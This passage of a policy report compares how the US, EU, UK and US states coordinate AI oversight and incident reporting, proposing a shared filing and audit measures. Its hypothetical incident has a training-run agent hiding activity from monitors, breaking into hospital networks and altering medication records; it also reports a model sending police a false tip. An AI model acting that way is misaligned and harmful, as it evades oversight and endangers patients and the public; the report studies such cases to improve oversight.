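The task force has six functions, according to National Law Review. It sorts out overlapping investigations, replaces the January task force, organises criminal and civil enforcement, recommends priorities, acts as the department's contact with Clayton's group and drafts guidance on prosecutions. The last function includes advice on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", so the office that coordinates cases against AI companies is also responsible for keeping their regulation light.

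The task force's main tool is notification. At its request, prosecutors should tell it when they seek to open an investigation, and again before they bring charges or settle. Suppose prosecutors in New York and San Francisco both start investigating the same developer over leaked customer data. Notification lets the task force assign the case to one office. Otherwise, the company gets two overlapping demands for documents, and one office may settle before the other has interviewed its witnesses.

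The memorandum does not appear to require the task force's approval, but National Law Review still expects the procedure to slow investigations. It also notes that defence lawyers gain another chance to argue their case, at a level above the local prosecutor. This deserves more attention than the delay, because a developer with good connections in Washington could ask the task force to discourage a case before a prosecutor has gathered the evidence.

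A time limit would help with both problems. The prosecutor would proceed unless the task force objected in writing within ten working days. The task force would also log every contact with the company's lawyers and send the log to the prosecutor in charge. Under the US chip licensing procedure, a department's silence already counts as consent.

### The European Union's division by product

The EU's AI Act divides oversight between the European Commission and national authorities. The Commission's AI Office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and it has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. National authorities supervise AI systems, the finished products that companies build with models. An AI Board with one representative from each member state advises both and tries to keep their practice consistent, but it can't overrule either. The AI Office attends the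 Board's meetings without a vote.

When a German company builds a tool for sorting emergency patients on top of an American model, the AI Office supervises the model and a German authority supervises the tool. If the German authority can't finish an investigation because it lacks information about the model, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office then has to supply what it considers relevant within 30 days, whereas CAISI and the NSA have no such deadline.

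The original Act still left many cases to the 27 member states, and many of them missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would centralise some of this work. The final law, in force since July 2026, makes the AI Office the supervisor of most systems built on a general-purpose model by the company that made the model. The office also supervises AI that forms part of the very large online platforms and search engines the Commission already oversees. National authorities kept sensitive areas, including law enforcement, border control, the courts and financial institutions.

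This removes an overlap for a frontier developer with its own chatbot, which no longer has to explain the same chatbot to several national authorities and the underlying model to Brussels. The AI Office also sees the model and the product together, so it can trace a fault from one to the other.

But competitors may now have different supervisors. If an American developer and a Spanish start-up build similar chatbots on the developer's model, the AI Office supervises the developer and a Spanish authority supervises the start-up. One supervisor could be stricter about the same feature, much as state and federal bank supervisors rated the same banks differently. The Board is meant to spot such differences, but it can only advise. Moving more cases to the Commission also strengthens an institution that promotes European AI, which is a reason to keep the Board's advice and the AI Office's replies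 public.

### The United Kingdom's forum and the call for one regulator

Britain relies mainly on consultation. In 2020 the competition authority, the data protection regulator and the communications regulator formed the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined the next year. The forum has no powers of its own. Its members share research, compare plans and try to give consistent guidance on technologies that concern more than one of them.

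In 2024 the regulators opened a pilot service for firms whose questions fell under more than one of them. A company that wanted to offer AI advice on pensions, for instance, could send one enquiry and get an informal joint answer on financial rules and personal data. This spares a small firm from working out which regulator to ask. The answer doesn't bind the regulators, who can still take different views once they see the finished product.

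The forum can only coordinate powers its members have. None of the four has the job of deciding whether a frontier model is safe to release. UK AISI could judge that, but it is not a regulator.

In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. A single regulator would give people harmed by automated decisions an obvious place to complain, and could examine dangers that no existing mandate covers. But it would have to learn what the financial and communications regulators already know about their industries. If it took over all their AI work, different regulators would supervise a bank's credit algorithm and its loans, so new boundary disputes would replace the old ones.

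A narrower body fits the gap better. Parliament could give one authority power over frontier models and the use of UK AISI's testers, and leave AI in banking or broadcasting to the existing regulators. The forum's members would then need a legal duty to answer each other's referrals. To address the committee's broader concern, the effect of AI on people's rights, people would still need a way to complain without knowing which regulator is responsible.

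### American states and the federal government

California and New York have passed laws requiring developers to report serious AI incidents, a duty that federal law does not impose. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, was amended to bring it close to California's law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report, and they report to a new office in the state's financial regulator.

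The overlap between two similar laws adds a modest burden. Fifty different laws would be much worse, especially for small developers, since the study of regulatory fragmentation found that it burdens small firms most. SB 53 already contains a partial remedy. The Office of Emergency Services can recognise a federal reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and a developer that follows the federal standard then also meets the state's reporting duty.

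The federal government has tried to override state laws instead. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December an executive order told the Attorney General to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It was formed in January, and the Justice Department's new task force has since absorbed it. Baker Botts compares the effort with the federal standards for airlines and car emissions, but Congress enacted those. The January task force could only litigate and coordinate within the executive branch, so its creation did not by itself displace any state law.

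At the state level, the attorneys general of Utah and North Carolina announced a bipartisan AI task force in November 2025. Mintz (2025) expected it to resist federal attempts to override state laws. Crowell & Moring's *Bipartisan State Attorneys General and Industry Leaders Launch National Task Force* (2025) reports that it was launched in partnership with developers including OpenAI and Microsoft, to work out "basic safeguards" for developers to follow. The task force could do both, but a group at any level of government that writes safeguards with the firms that will follow them needs outside reviewers.

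The argument for replacing state laws with one national rule is strong in principle, since a model released in California is immediately available in Ohio, but it is much weaker while no national rule exists. El Cronista reports that Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, so striking down SB 53 and the RAISE Act now would replace two overlapping laws with none. Congress could avoid this by delaying any override until a federal reporting duty takes effect.

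### One incident, several reports

A hypothetical case shows how these duties would combine. At noon on Monday 1 March 2027, an American developer discovers that an agent in a training run hid its activity from the company's monitors, broke into the networks of a group of European hospitals and changed medication records. Several patients became seriously ill, but the hospitals have since restored the records. The developer sells in California, New York and the EU, and it has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

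| Recipient | Basis | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| New York's new office | RAISE Act | Thursday 4 March, noon |
| EU AI Office | AI Act; five days for a cyberattack under the code | Saturday 6 March |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 | Tuesday 16 March |
| NIST | Voluntary practices | No legal deadline |
| NSA | Voluntary practices | No legal deadline |
| CISA | Voluntary practices | No legal deadline |

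That makes six first reports, three of them compulsory, with three legal deadlines. The EU's code also calls for a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. If the developer finished its repairs on 22 March, this seventh report would be due by 21 May. Michael's new process might add an eighth. The hospitals would also have to file their own reports under privacy and cybersecurity law.

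If each first report took 20 hours of staff time, again an invented figure, the developer would spend 120 hours on them. A frontier developer has enough staff for that, but the few engineers who understand what the agent did would have to work on the reports while also stopping it from happening again, and the two earliest deadlines fall in the first week.

Separate reports also become inconsistent as the developer learns more. Suppose it believes on 4 March that the agent reached two hospitals, then finds a third on 10 March. The reports already sent to New York and Brussels say two, while the later report to California says three. Unless someone sends corrections, the three authorities will investigate what look like slightly different events.

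#### A shared filing

All five American recipients could accept one form through one portal. The developer would submit the known facts within 72 hours, mark them as preliminary, and add a page for anything a particular law requires. Each correction would reach every recipient at once. The EU would still get a separate report, because neither side is likely to send details of an unrepaired weakness directly to the other's officials. This would cut the first reports from six to two and the legal deadlines from three to two. If the shared form took 30 hours, the total time would drop from 120 hours to 50.

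California's recognition clause provides part of the legal basis, but a voluntary federal channel is unlikely to count as equivalent to the state's own duty. A mandatory federal standard of the kind Clayton is considering could qualify. New York would have to accept the same form, by agreement or by amending its law.

There are good objections to a shared form. Every report would be due by the shortest deadline, so California would receive reports within 3 days instead of the current 15, when developers know less about what happened. A single database of unrepaired weaknesses would also attract attackers, so the form should leave out working attack code. Developers would give that code directly to the testers who need it.

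Getting companies to report candidly is a bigger problem. Hoefer points out that the most useful report covers what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short, and that a prosecutor or plaintiff would want the same information. If every report also goes to officials who can fine the company, its lawyers will edit it. A body without enforcement powers could receive the full account, as NASA receives pilots' reports, and pass on only the facts that each law requires. The report could not be used as evidence, but investigators could still gather the same facts elsewhere. One existing protection, a 2015 law covering companies that share information about cyber threats, was due to expire in December 2026, according to Channel NewsAsia.

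#### Definitions and clocks

A shared form doesn't help with incidents that nobody has to report. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the October practices, which define a control incident as an agent taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. The practices also cover near-misses, which create a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident. They exclude cases where an agent follows an attacker's hidden instruction, because the agent was instructed to act.

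The compulsory reporting duties are narrower. SB 53 makes a loss of control reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, so developers would probably not have had to report the visa applications that helped set off the federal response, either in California or under New York's similar law. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that the AI Act's definition of a reportable incident would not have covered the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face either. The only plausible category was serious harm to property, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. The code of practice adds cyberattacks, but it binds only the developers that sign it.

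Agreeing on a definition can take longer than building a reporting portal. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials had still not settled which incidents count. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security found 45 federal requirements to report such incidents across 22 agencies. For AI reporting, three or four authorities could still agree on a definition before each writes its own.

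They would also have to agree on when the deadline starts. In another episode that Hoefer describes, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company noticed in late September and told the police in early October. A 72-hour limit that runs from discovery might have brought the report forward by a few days, but the company took about two months to notice the tip. So the form should record when the incident happened, when the developer detected it and when the developer reported it, so that officials can see whether a delay was in detection or reporting.

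### Measuring whether coordination works

An outside body such as GAO, or an inspector general, could track four measures. The coordinator shouldn't track them, because the results partly reflect the coordinator's own performance.

The first is conflicting orders, where a firm can't obey one instruction from a government without disobeying another from the same government. Companies would report them to the auditor, and the bodies involved would have 30 days to say which instruction stands. A strict count would narrowly exclude the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, since the company could comply while other agencies went on using its models. It belongs in a second column, for cases where bodies of the same government treat a firm in opposite ways.

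Time to decision should run from the first filing to the final answer, including any days on which officials paused the clock. The auditor should publish the median and the slowest cases, because an average can obscure both. If nine licences take 10 days each and a tenth takes 200, the average is 29 days. An office can also lower its median by approving everything, so the auditor should recheck a sample of the quick decisions.

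A referral is unanswered if one body sends another a case or question and has no substantive reply after 30 days, the limit the AI Office has for information about models. Taking the case, declining it with a reason or asking for specific facts would count as a substantive reply, but a note that the matter is "under review" would not. This measure would catch the kind of case GAO worried about with boating equipment, where each agency could assume the other was acting.

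A body that never reverses a decision probably isn't learning from new evidence, so the auditor should count only reversals for which officials write no reason within a week. By that standard, the United States had at least two in 2026: the testing announcement that disappeared from the Commerce Department's website in May, and the lifting of the restrictions on Anthropic's models in June, for which Commerce published no technical explanation. If a reason is secret, the auditor could read the full version and confirm that officials wrote it in time.

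There are so few frontier developers that one conflicting order a year could affect a sixth of the industry. Percentages would mean little, so the auditor should describe each case and name the bodies involved.
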